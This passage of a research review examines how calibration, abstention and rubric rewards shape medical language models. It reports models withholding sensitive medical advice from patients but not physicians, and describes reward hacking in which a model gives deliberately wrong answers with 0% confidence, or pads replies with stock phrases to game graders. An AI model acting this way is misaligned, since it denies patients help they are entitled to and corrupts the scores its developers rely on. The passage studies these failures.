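Jha and colleagues also tried teaching Granite to abstain before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning at r = −0.25, it abstained on 21% of questions, compared with 7% without the fine-tuning. The share of right answers fell by 7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 6, so the extra abstentions were no better targeted than the random ones in the fine-tuning data.

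Marking only the questions Granite had got wrong, a more sensible way to choose the examples, didn't help either. Abstention stayed between 4% and 8% at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1.

### Rewarding an accurate percentage

A reward for abstaining teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the percentage itself. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward subtracts the squared error of the confidence, the quantity that the Brier score averages:

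reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

If a model has probability p of being right and states confidence q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average if it states 0.6, and only 0.20 if it states 1.0. The reward is always highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. Its average reward is then p², which increases with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

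Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

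| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was about one point less accurate than a model trained only for accuracy, but it nearly eliminated the calibration error. The accuracy-only model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 matches its error rate.

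The first two rows also give a paired comparison, which medical research mostly lacks. On the other datasets, accuracy-only training left accuracy about the same and raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. The same training barely changed ECE there when it started from other models. ECE stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. RLCR's benefit was more consistent, with an ECE of 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B.

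The comparison with the model rewarded for abstaining is not entirely fair. That model earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining, so answering paid off only when its chance of being right was above 50%. For the test, the researchers told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence as a percentage, which it hadn't been trained to give. The result shows that learning to abstain doesn't teach a model to state accurate percentages, but it doesn't show that the model abstained badly.

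Most of RLCR's gain came from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. Asking the accuracy-only model for the same written analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's ECE was just 0.09 even without the analysis. Omitting the analysis also saves computation by shortening the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

The average ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets combines underconfidence on some questions with overconfidence on others. On common-sense questions, the RLCR model was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because a model with 91% accuracy can't be overconfident by more than 0.09 on average. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, the model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, so it must have been mostly overconfident. A hospital that withheld answers below 76% confidence could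 lose many correct answers on easy material and still release wrong ones about rare facts.

RLCR also doesn't stop a model from making things up. Asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, while the accuracy-only model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The lower number is much better for a reader who sees it. But the reward still favours guessing over admitting ignorance, so someone else has to decide which answers to withhold. If a guess has probability p of being correct and the model reports that as its confidence, it earns p² on average, while "I don't know" with 0% confidence earns nothing.

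### Rewarding calibration alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains only the model's stated confidence, with no separate reward for accuracy. The model answers first, and training treats that answer as fixed. If the stated confidence is q, the reward is log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The average reward is also highest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, but this reward penalizes near-certainty more heavily than a squared error does. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.67 if the model states 60% confidence, −0.98 if it states 90% and −1.85 if it states 99%.

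Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to express honest confidence on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and used MedQA to test whether the skill carried over to medicine. They report that calibration improved substantially and that the improvement extended to unseen tasks without further training. If honest confidence learned from trivia carries over to medical exams, developers may not need many medical questions to teach it.

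Such gains can be judged against the untrained model. Its stated confidence on TriviaQA was poor, with an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. Measuring the agreement between several sampled answers, which needs no training, gave an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82. Training has to come close to that to be worthwhile, although a trained model has the advantage of needing only one answer. Training the confidence alone can make the confidence stated for a wrong MedQA answer more accurate, but it can't correct the answer.

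Keeping the answer fixed is essential because, if a calibration reward also trains the answer, the model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in Qwen 2.5 3B. On easy problems from a mathematics dataset, the model was right 95% of the time after accuracy-only training, but only 0.01% of the time after training with the logarithmic reward alone and 0.03% with the squared-error reward alone. Damani and colleagues found the same result in a larger model, which ended with an accuracy and an ECE of zero.

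Adding a reward for accuracy prevents the collapse only if it is large enough relative to the penalty for miscalibration. For example, doubling the squared-error term in RLCR's reward makes the average reward for an honest answer 2p² − p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model would do better on those questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero. With accuracy plus the logarithmic reward, the same problem occurs when p is below about 65%.

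Tan and colleagues tested these combinations on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Squared error counted double | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy plus logarithmic reward | 20.2% | 2.0% |

The model gave up more often on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. Sometimes it wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is an honest abstention, and a 50% threshold might be reasonable. But on a harder mathematics dataset, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost nothing even on the easy problems, where accuracy-only training achieved 53%, because the model had stopped attempting problems, including ones it could have solved.

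The collapse doesn't always happen. When Damani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with accuracy plus the logarithmic reward, it still answered 59.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly. A developer could therefore test a flawed reward on one dataset, see no damage, and discover the problem only on harder questions.

Medical models might need a reward that errs toward caution by penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed several such rewards. The most cautious one produced well-calibrated confidence on one mathematics dataset with little loss of accuracy, but on a harder dataset it reduced accuracy on the easy problems from 53% to 33%.

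### Separate updates for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues, whose work on rising confidence after GRPO is discussed earlier, argue that when a model is overconfident, optimizing for accuracy and optimizing for calibration would change its weights in opposite directions. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), therefore applies the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

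The confidence reward is the negative of the gap between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the answer's own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the share of right answers in its group. If five of eight sampled answers are right, the share is 0.625. With equal weights, the target is then 0.81 for each right answer and 0.31 for each wrong one. The group share is a steadier guide than a single answer's score because one lucky guess changes it much less.

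On five mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen3-8B as the starting model, the averages were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, accuracy-only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's calibration is only slightly better than RLCR's, so its main advantage is accuracy, which is 4.3 points higher. Training both parts of the response together, with the rest of the method unchanged, lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled the ECE to 0.258, which supports training them separately.

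The evidence that RLCR sacrifices accuracy is weaker. Ma and colleagues compare RLCR with a GRPO model that scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence. When it had to state one, it scored 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR. This is close to what Damani and colleagues found, though on AIME24 alone RLCR lost 7 points. The two theories are also compatible, because the proof behind RLCR concerns the best policy a model could reach, while the argument for DCPO concerns the direction of each training step.

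DCPO also has a theoretical flaw, which Tan and colleagues point out: its reward is not a proper scoring rule, so stating honest confidence doesn't always earn the most reward. With the equal weights in the example, a model that is right 60% of the time, and can't tell which of its answers are right, would earn the most by stating 80% confidence. Using group accuracy alone as the target would fix this, but that version had a worse ECE in the experiments, 0.209. An improper reward can evidently work better than a proper one, at least on mathematics, which is more reason to test DCPO on medical questions before relying on it.

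### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed reward for abstaining builds one threshold into the model, but the earlier example needed two for the same question, 76% for the patient on land and 20% for the patient on a ship. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) used a method they call RLEC to train a single model to follow whatever threshold the user writes in the prompt.

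If the user asks for a target t, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). By the threshold rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at a target of 90%.

An earlier attempt to train with this reward failed because the model behaved the same whatever the target. He et al. trace the failure to the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with four right answers and four wrong ones, a target of 50% gives rewards of 1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A target of 90% gives rewards of 1 and −9, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the larger penalty is cancelled out and the advantages are again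 +1 and −1. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the advantages rarely depended on the target.

RLEC omits the division, which makes the advantages +5 and −5 at the 90% target. Penalties that large can destabilize training, because a few groups with high targets dominate the updates. RLEC gradually shrinks all the rewards for high targets by the same factor during training, which does not change the threshold.

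On eight benchmarks of mathematics, factual knowledge and science, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the target was zero and the model had to answer every question, it did only slightly worse than after accuracy-only training, getting 57.4% right compared with 58.2%.

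Models trained with RLEC respond much more to stated penalties than the eleven frontier models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested, which barely reacted to a penalty of 100 points. The researchers also argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every level of risk, but the RLEC results are good evidence that the training method was at least part of the problem.

But a user who asked for 90% accuracy got 81% on average, and the shortfall was far larger on obscure facts. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, RLEC's accuracy fell short by an average of 38 percentage points across the ten targets tested, compared with 39 for the accuracy-only model, which did not adjust to the target. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, RLEC's average shortfall was 1.5 points. A doctor might therefore get roughly the requested reliability on textbook material but far less on a rare side effect, with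 no warning about which case applies.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, RLEC did slightly worse on a combined score than RLCR plus a rule that withholds answers below the target (0.214 versus 0.235). In a 30-billion-parameter model, it did slightly better (0.261 versus 0.236). RLEC allows finer control, since the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1. But RLCR lets a patient, a nurse and a specialist each apply their own threshold to the same stated confidence after the model has answered. None of the eight benchmarks is a medical exam.

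### Rewards for individual claims

All of these rewards depend on the final answer. Suppose a model recommends nitrofurantoin for the pregnant woman with 95% confidence, but its reasoning includes a made-up allergy. RLCR and the three-way reward would both give it nearly the maximum score. *Clinical-R1* found that accuracy and unsupported claims could rise together under GRPO, and better-calibrated confidence in the answer wouldn't prevent that. Jha and colleagues write that their trained models' outputs contained fewer unsupported claims, but they give no count.

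Rewarding each claim separately addresses fabrication more directly. In a method Tan and colleagues describe for longer answers, the model attaches a confidence to every sentence and a judge decides whether the sentence is factually correct. The reward is logarithmic, as in *Rewarding Doubt*. For the invented allergy, the model would receive a higher reward for stating 5% confidence than 95%, and software could then hide all sentences with confidence below a chosen cutoff.

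If such a reward were based on the share of sentences that are true, a model could score well by writing two safe sentences and leaving out the warning that doctors avoid nitrofurantoin near the due date. Rewarding the number of true sentences could lead the model to pad its answer with textbook facts. A developer would also need to reward completeness, which is one purpose of the rubric rewards used to train models for medical dialogue.

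The judge that decides whether a claim is supported can also be wrong. Jang and colleagues found that even human readers often disagree about this. A judge's errors distort the score in an evaluation. If the judge is used in training, the model is also rewarded for any false statement that the judge tends to accept, so it makes such statements more often.

### From exam options to open questions

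Abstention learned on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to questions without options. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems at r = −0.25, its wrong answers fell from 54% to 34%, but only because it got better at mathematics. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of problems, which was too rare for the reward to influence how often it abstained. After training, it never abstained. A multiple-choice exam avoids this problem by listing abstention as one of the options.

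Teaching the model to abstain before reinforcement learning did produce abstentions, but it also greatly reduced the number of correct answers. With the randomly chosen examples, the model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 39%. Jha and colleagues compare this with the untrained model and conclude that the training halved the errors while losing about 10 points of accuracy. The fairer comparison is with reinforcement learning alone, which got 66% right and 34% wrong. By that comparison, the model lost 31 points of right answers to avoid 8 points of wrong ones. If an abstention counts as zero, this breaks even only when a wrong answer does almost four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

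Confidence rewards are easier to apply to open questions because the model always states a confidence level that can be rewarded. The RLCR model was trained on questions with short written answers rather than lettered options, and it handled missing information fairly well. On HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary paragraphs removed, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.54 for the model trained only for accuracy, and its AUROC was 0.80. In one example, the question was about an actor's nationality, and every paragraph that gave it had been removed. The model wrote that the text didn't contain the answer but still answered "French".

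It did much worse on GPQA, a set of expert-written biology, physics and chemistry questions that is probably the closest of the test sets to a difficult medical exam. Its AUROC there was only 0.55, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

Training on one kind of question can also cause errors on others. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a version of their model on written analyses of uncertainty before applying RLCR to mathematics. On other subjects, it often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer slot. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised its accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%. A medical model trained only to produce an answer letter and a confidence percentage could develop a similar problem, and exam scores wouldn't reveal it.

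Even short open questions are simpler than most medical advice, because a program can mark each answer right or wrong. A reply to the pregnant woman might name the right drug, the wrong number of days and a sensible reason to call a doctor. If the model gave the whole reply a confidence of 70%, she couldn't tell whether the uncertainty was about the drug or how long to take it. Tan and colleagues leave partly correct answers to future work.

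## Clarifying questions, referral and the harm of withheld answers

An exam can list "I don't know" as an option, but a patient who gets that reply still doesn't know what to do. Suppose a pregnant woman with a bladder infection asks a chatbot whether she can take nitrofurantoin left over from last year. A good reply would ask how many weeks pregnant she is, warn her that a fever or pain in her side needs same-day care, and send her to a clinician for a urine test. The model can do all of this without knowing whether the drug is safe for her.

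Patients also leave out facts that an exam writer would include. Gringras cites a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which people who used language models for medical advice did no better than a control group, although the same models identified 94.9% of the conditions when tested alone. One possible reason is that users didn't mention the decisive fact and the models didn't ask for it.

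### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, evaluates written replies to health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades each reply against these criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication quality, instruction-following and use of context. Some deal with asking for missing facts, hedging and emergency referral.

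An invented set of criteria for the pregnant woman's question shows how this kind of scoring works:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks how many weeks pregnant she is | +7 |
| Says that fever or pain in her side needs same-day care | +8 |
| Sends her to a clinician for a urine test | +5 |
| Says that nitrofurantoin is safe throughout pregnancy | −8 |

The score is the points earned divided by the 20 positive points available. A reply that asks about her stage of pregnancy and names the danger signs scores 75%. A reply of "I don't know, see a clinician for a urine test" scores 25%, and a confident "yes, it's safe throughout pregnancy" scores −40%.

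In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench and the reasoning model o3 scored 59.8%. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and o3 scored 31.6%. This suggests that reasoning models are not always worse at conversation. But the models differ in more than their reasoning, and o3 could have scored higher by being more accurate, without asking more questions.

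An average score can also hide poor performance on rare emergencies. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of them, suicidal crises 4.5% (about 15 conversations) and psychosis 0.9% (about three). A model could mishandle all 18 conversations about suicidal crises and psychosis with almost no effect on its overall score.

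HealthBench Professional, one of two more specialized benchmarks OpenAI has since released, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, about 11 points more than the same model on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Details of the test software may affect how well a model appears to use context. *MDIA* (2026) reports that a reference script gives the model only the user's last message, although the criteria are meant for a model that has seen the whole conversation. A model tested this way might ask for a fact the doctor had already supplied.

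*InclusionMed* (2026), an index that ranks 22 recent models on five benchmarks, kept HealthBench Professional but dropped the original HealthBench because it no longer separated the models well enough. On HealthBench Professional, the index's top ten models all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. Gemini 4 Argon led the index with 49.1 out of 100, but none of the five benchmarks mainly tests how well models help patients and the public. A high rank is therefore little evidence that a model will send patients to hospital when they need to go.

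The second benchmark, MentalHealthBench, does include ordinary users. It has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies and 53.5% are not acute, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria worth from −10 to +10 points, and a third reviewed them. OpenAI concludes that models have improved but still struggle to ask for the right context and judge urgency. Because OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results, independent replication would help.

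OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free ChatGPT users, missed fewer danger signs and less often failed to ask for context than older models and physicians did. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* points out that nobody outside the company has verified this.

### Criteria as training rewards

Developers can turn such criteria into a reward for GRPO by having a grader score each sampled reply. If a medical model wrote the three replies to the pregnant woman, their average score would be 20%. The reply that asked a question and named the danger signs would be 55 points above average, the bare referral 5 points above, and the false reassurance 60 points below. *When and What to Ask* (2026) applies this kind of training, which it calls rubric-guided, to clarifying questions.

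A model trained this way could learn to ask questions without learning when to ask them. Suppose 60% of training cases lack a key fact and give 7 points for asking about it, while the other 40% are complete and have no criterion about questions. A model that always asks would average 4.2 points per case from these criteria, the same as one that asks only when a fact is missing, so the scoring doesn't reward telling the two kinds of case apart. Deducting 5 points for a needless question would lower the first model's average to 2.2 and leave the second's unchanged.

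The same applies to danger signs and referrals. A model could end every reply with "go to the emergency department if your symptoms get worse" and earn points wherever a criterion mentions emergencies. If the physician instead wrote "names fever and pain in the side" as the criterion, the stock phrase would earn no points. Specific criteria are harder to game, but they take physicians longer to write.

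Developers also need to know whether a question was important. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) adapts HealthBench conversations into a test of follow-up questions and labels how much each question matters to the diagnosis. The test doesn't show what the model would do with the patient's reply. A model could ask how many weeks pregnant the woman is, learn that she is at 39 weeks, and still recommend nitrofurantoin.

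### BODHI

BODHI (Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble and Inquisitive) uses prompts to make a model ask more questions, so it needs no retraining (Arslan et al., 2026, *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*). The model works in two passes (The Brighter Side of News, *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*). In the first, it classifies the task, estimates its uncertainty, lists the missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and flags danger signs. In the second, it uses these notes to write its reply to the clinician. The framework chooses one of four approaches based on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case, including answering directly when the case is simple and confidence is high, and referring to a human expert when the case is complex and confidence is low.

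Arslan et al. tested two older, small models on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, with five runs each. (The Korea Times (2026) refers to 1,000 cases, apparently the same 200 counted five times.)

| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With BODHI | GPT-4o-mini alone | With BODHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with appropriate clarifying questions | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
| Overall score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

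Communication quality fell by about 12 percentage points for both models. The researchers argue that confident statements sound more polished, so the benchmark may penalize the caution that makes a model safer. The drop may also reflect that a reply full of caveats and questions can be harder to use. Only a test with clinicians could separate the two explanations. Each question also delays the answer, and the extra pass adds computation. The overall score combines accuracy with other qualities, so it doesn't show whether the models' medical claims became more or less accurate.

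The prompt tells the model to write clarifying questions before every reply, so the rise in questions is less impressive than it looks. The researchers' own page, Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, says models should ask questions "nearly always" on these cases. The test therefore can't show whether a model with BODHI would stop asking once it had all the facts it needed.

With BODHI, GPT-4o-mini asked a question in nearly three quarters of its replies, but its overall score rose by only 2.2 points. Its replies may have taken the form of careful ones without the medical judgement, although the true gain could be larger if the scoring counts negative averages as zero. GPT-4.1-mini gained 16.6 points. Even so, o3 scored 31.6% on the full HealthBench Hard without BODHI, so a stronger model may help more than a better prompt.

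Arslan et al. also report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 11.56 for GPT-4.1-mini's gain in overall score. Cohen's d divides a gain by a standard deviation, so a gain of 16.6 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Scores on individual cases almost certainly vary far more than that, so the effect size probably reflects how similar the averages of the five runs were. It is therefore weak evidence of how consistently BODHI helps individual patients.

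Maximin Lange, one of the researchers, told Managed Healthcare Executive (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026) that they have tested the framework only on written cases. They plan to test it next with clinicians in their ordinary work.

### Triage: too little care and too much

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage means sending a patient to less urgent care than they need, such as a routine appointment for a heart attack, and over-triage means sending them to more urgent care than necessary.

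OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. In a structured test in *Nature Medicine* by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), it had an under-triage rate of 52%, according to Gringras. That rate is alarming for a product that people may consult instead of calling a doctor. But Gringras doesn't give an over-triage rate, and the under-triage rate alone isn't enough to establish what went wrong.

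Suppose 10 of 100 users have an emergency, and a chatbot sends five of them to hospital. If it also sends only two of the other 90, it can usually tell who is seriously ill but refers too few people, so lowering its referral threshold would help. If it sends 45 of the other 90, it cannot pick out the emergencies, and a lower threshold would mostly send more healthy people to hospital. A chatbot that sent all 100 would have an under-triage rate of zero but cause 90 needless visits.

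In 2026, Transluce, an independent research organization, ran a larger test of how models respond to people in a mental health crisis. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less obvious cases, such as role-play about suicide. The results are encouraging for mental health, but the test didn't measure how often models send people to hospital unnecessarily or how well they recognize physical emergencies.

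### More withholding from laypeople

The woman who was running out of alprazolam comes from *IatroBench*, in which Gringras tested six models on 60 scenarios, ten times each. To measure withholding, he compared omission harm (scored out of 4) across 22 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair gave the same clinical facts, but one was written as if by a patient and the other as if by a physician.

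He also checked whether each reply included specific steps. Some were correct but likely to trigger a model's caution, such as giving the schedule for reducing the dose. The last two columns show how often the models provided these sensitive steps:

| Model | Omission harm, patient | Omission harm, physician | Sensitive steps, patient | Sensitive steps, physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 73.8% | 90.0% |
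| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 72.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.15 | 0.85 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.53 | 2.15 | 35.4% | 54.8% |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 | 0.78 | 79.0% | 87.6% |

All five models left out more when a patient asked than when a physician did. On average, they gave patients 68.9% of the sensitive steps and physicians 82.0%. For other steps, such as confirming that it is dangerous to stop the drug abruptly, the difference was only 1.7 percentage points. This supports the view that the models were withholding sensitive advice in particular.

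Claude Opus 4.6 fits that explanation less well. It also gave physicians more of the other steps (87.6%, compared with 75.5% for patients), so it may simply write fuller answers for physicians. It had the largest gap in omission harm, but DeepSeek and Llama 4 had larger gaps in how often they gave the sensitive steps.

The sixth model, GPT-5.2, had the opposite problem. A filter removed 33.2% of its replies to physicians but none of its replies to patients, apparently because the physicians' versions contained more drug names and doses. For a question about rationing insulin, the filter removed nine of ten replies to the physician.

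Gringras then rewrote the five pairs with the largest gaps as questions from a lawyer and from a layperson with a background in pharmacology. Every model except Llama 4 omitted almost nothing from its answers to either, although the lawyer's version added no clinical information. A patient could apparently get the plan by sounding like a professional, even though sounding like one has little to do with whether she could follow the plan safely.

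The questions also differed in more than who was asking, since a physician might request a protocol while a patient described her situation. The lawyer results weaken this explanation for the gap, but they cover only the pairs where the gap was already largest.

These rates don't show how often models withhold advice in ordinary use. Gringras wrote the scenarios so that good care would conflict with a model's caution, and kept only those that had caused problems for at least four models in a pilot. Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the models, including itself. Two physicians checked 100 responses and agreed with its scores about as well as they agreed with each other. When Gringras left Opus out and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the gap shrank to 0.27 points.

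### Does penalizing harm make silence the best policy?

The threshold rule supports Gringras's argument that a model trained mainly to avoid harmful statements does best by refusing when it is unsure. Suppose a harmful answer scores −1, and a good answer and silence both score 0. The threshold for answering is then (0 + 1) / (0 + 1), or 1, so the model gains nothing by answering even when it is certain, and loses on average when it isn't. An accuracy-only reward has the opposite flaw, a threshold of zero.

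The result changes if good answers also earn something. If a good answer scores +1, a harmful one −9 and silence 0, the model should answer only when the probability of a good answer is above 0.90. If silence scores −2 because the patient needs the information, that threshold falls to 0.70. Penalizing harm therefore makes silence the best policy only when the reward for helping is too small. Developers usually reward helpfulness too, and Gringras notes that Anthropic's published principles put helpfulness above harmlessness when withholding an answer would do harm. But outsiders can't check how much weight either receives in training.

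Before the experiment, he ranked the models by how much safety training they appeared to have had, and predicted that the more heavily trained ones would have a larger gap between patients and physicians. The correlation was 0.10, but with five models the test could have detected only a nearly perfect relationship, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

Other results point against a simple trade-off between making harmful statements and withholding information. Gringras writes that Opus and GPT-5.2, which made the fewest harmful statements, also withheld the most. But in his results table, Opus has the lowest average omission harm of all six models over the full set of scenarios (0.79) and very low commission harm (0.16 on a scale of 0 to 3). Llama 4, which he ranked as having the least safety training, had the highest omission harm (2.28), probably because it knew less.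 A more direct test would compare one model before and after safety training, and then after training that also penalized omissions.

A HealthBench-style reward penalizes omissions, because a reply that leaves out the danger signs doesn't earn the points for them, but this works only if the grader detects what is missing. Detailed scoring against a physician's list of four to eight critical actions per scenario found some omission harm in 372 responses, yet a standard language-model judge gave 303 of them (81.5%) an omission-harm score of zero. The judge tended to credit replies for engaging with the topic, even if they left the patient without a usable plan. These results are a good argument for specific grading criteria.

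Correct refusals can also leave out information the patient needs. In six control scenarios, caution was the right response, for example when a patient asked for an insulin dose without giving the information needed to calculate it. The models' answers rarely contained anything dangerous, but their average omission harm was 1.15. Some properly declined to give a dose but didn't explain why it depends on the individual, and that explanation would have told the patient what to find out next.

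### Numbers for worried patients

A milder form of withholding is declining to give a number when a patient asks what a risk term means. In March 2025, *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* put 800 questions about ten such terms, including "rare" and "common", to each of four models. GPT-4o declined 93.5% of the time, Gemini 2.0 93.0%, Grok 2.0 76.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30.9%.

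Models had 4.63 times the odds of declining to give a number when the question was worded anxiously, and 3.25 times the odds when the condition was severe. With anxious wording, Claude declined 42.8% of the time and Grok declined 91.0% of the time. Replies to anxious questions were also 69% longer, though they were less likely to include a number. The models could give numbers when the researchers' instructions required them, so inability doesn't explain the refusals.

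However, some of the models' numbers were far too high for drug labels. European guidance uses "rare" for side effects that affect between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients, but the models put it at 4.2% on average, 42 times the upper limit. They put "common" at 16.5% to 65.5%, although the guidance limits it to 10%. These figures are closer to what laypeople think the words mean, but they could alarm someone reading a drug leaflet. If the leaflet follows the European guidance, the helpful answer is that "rare" means at most one patient in 1,000.
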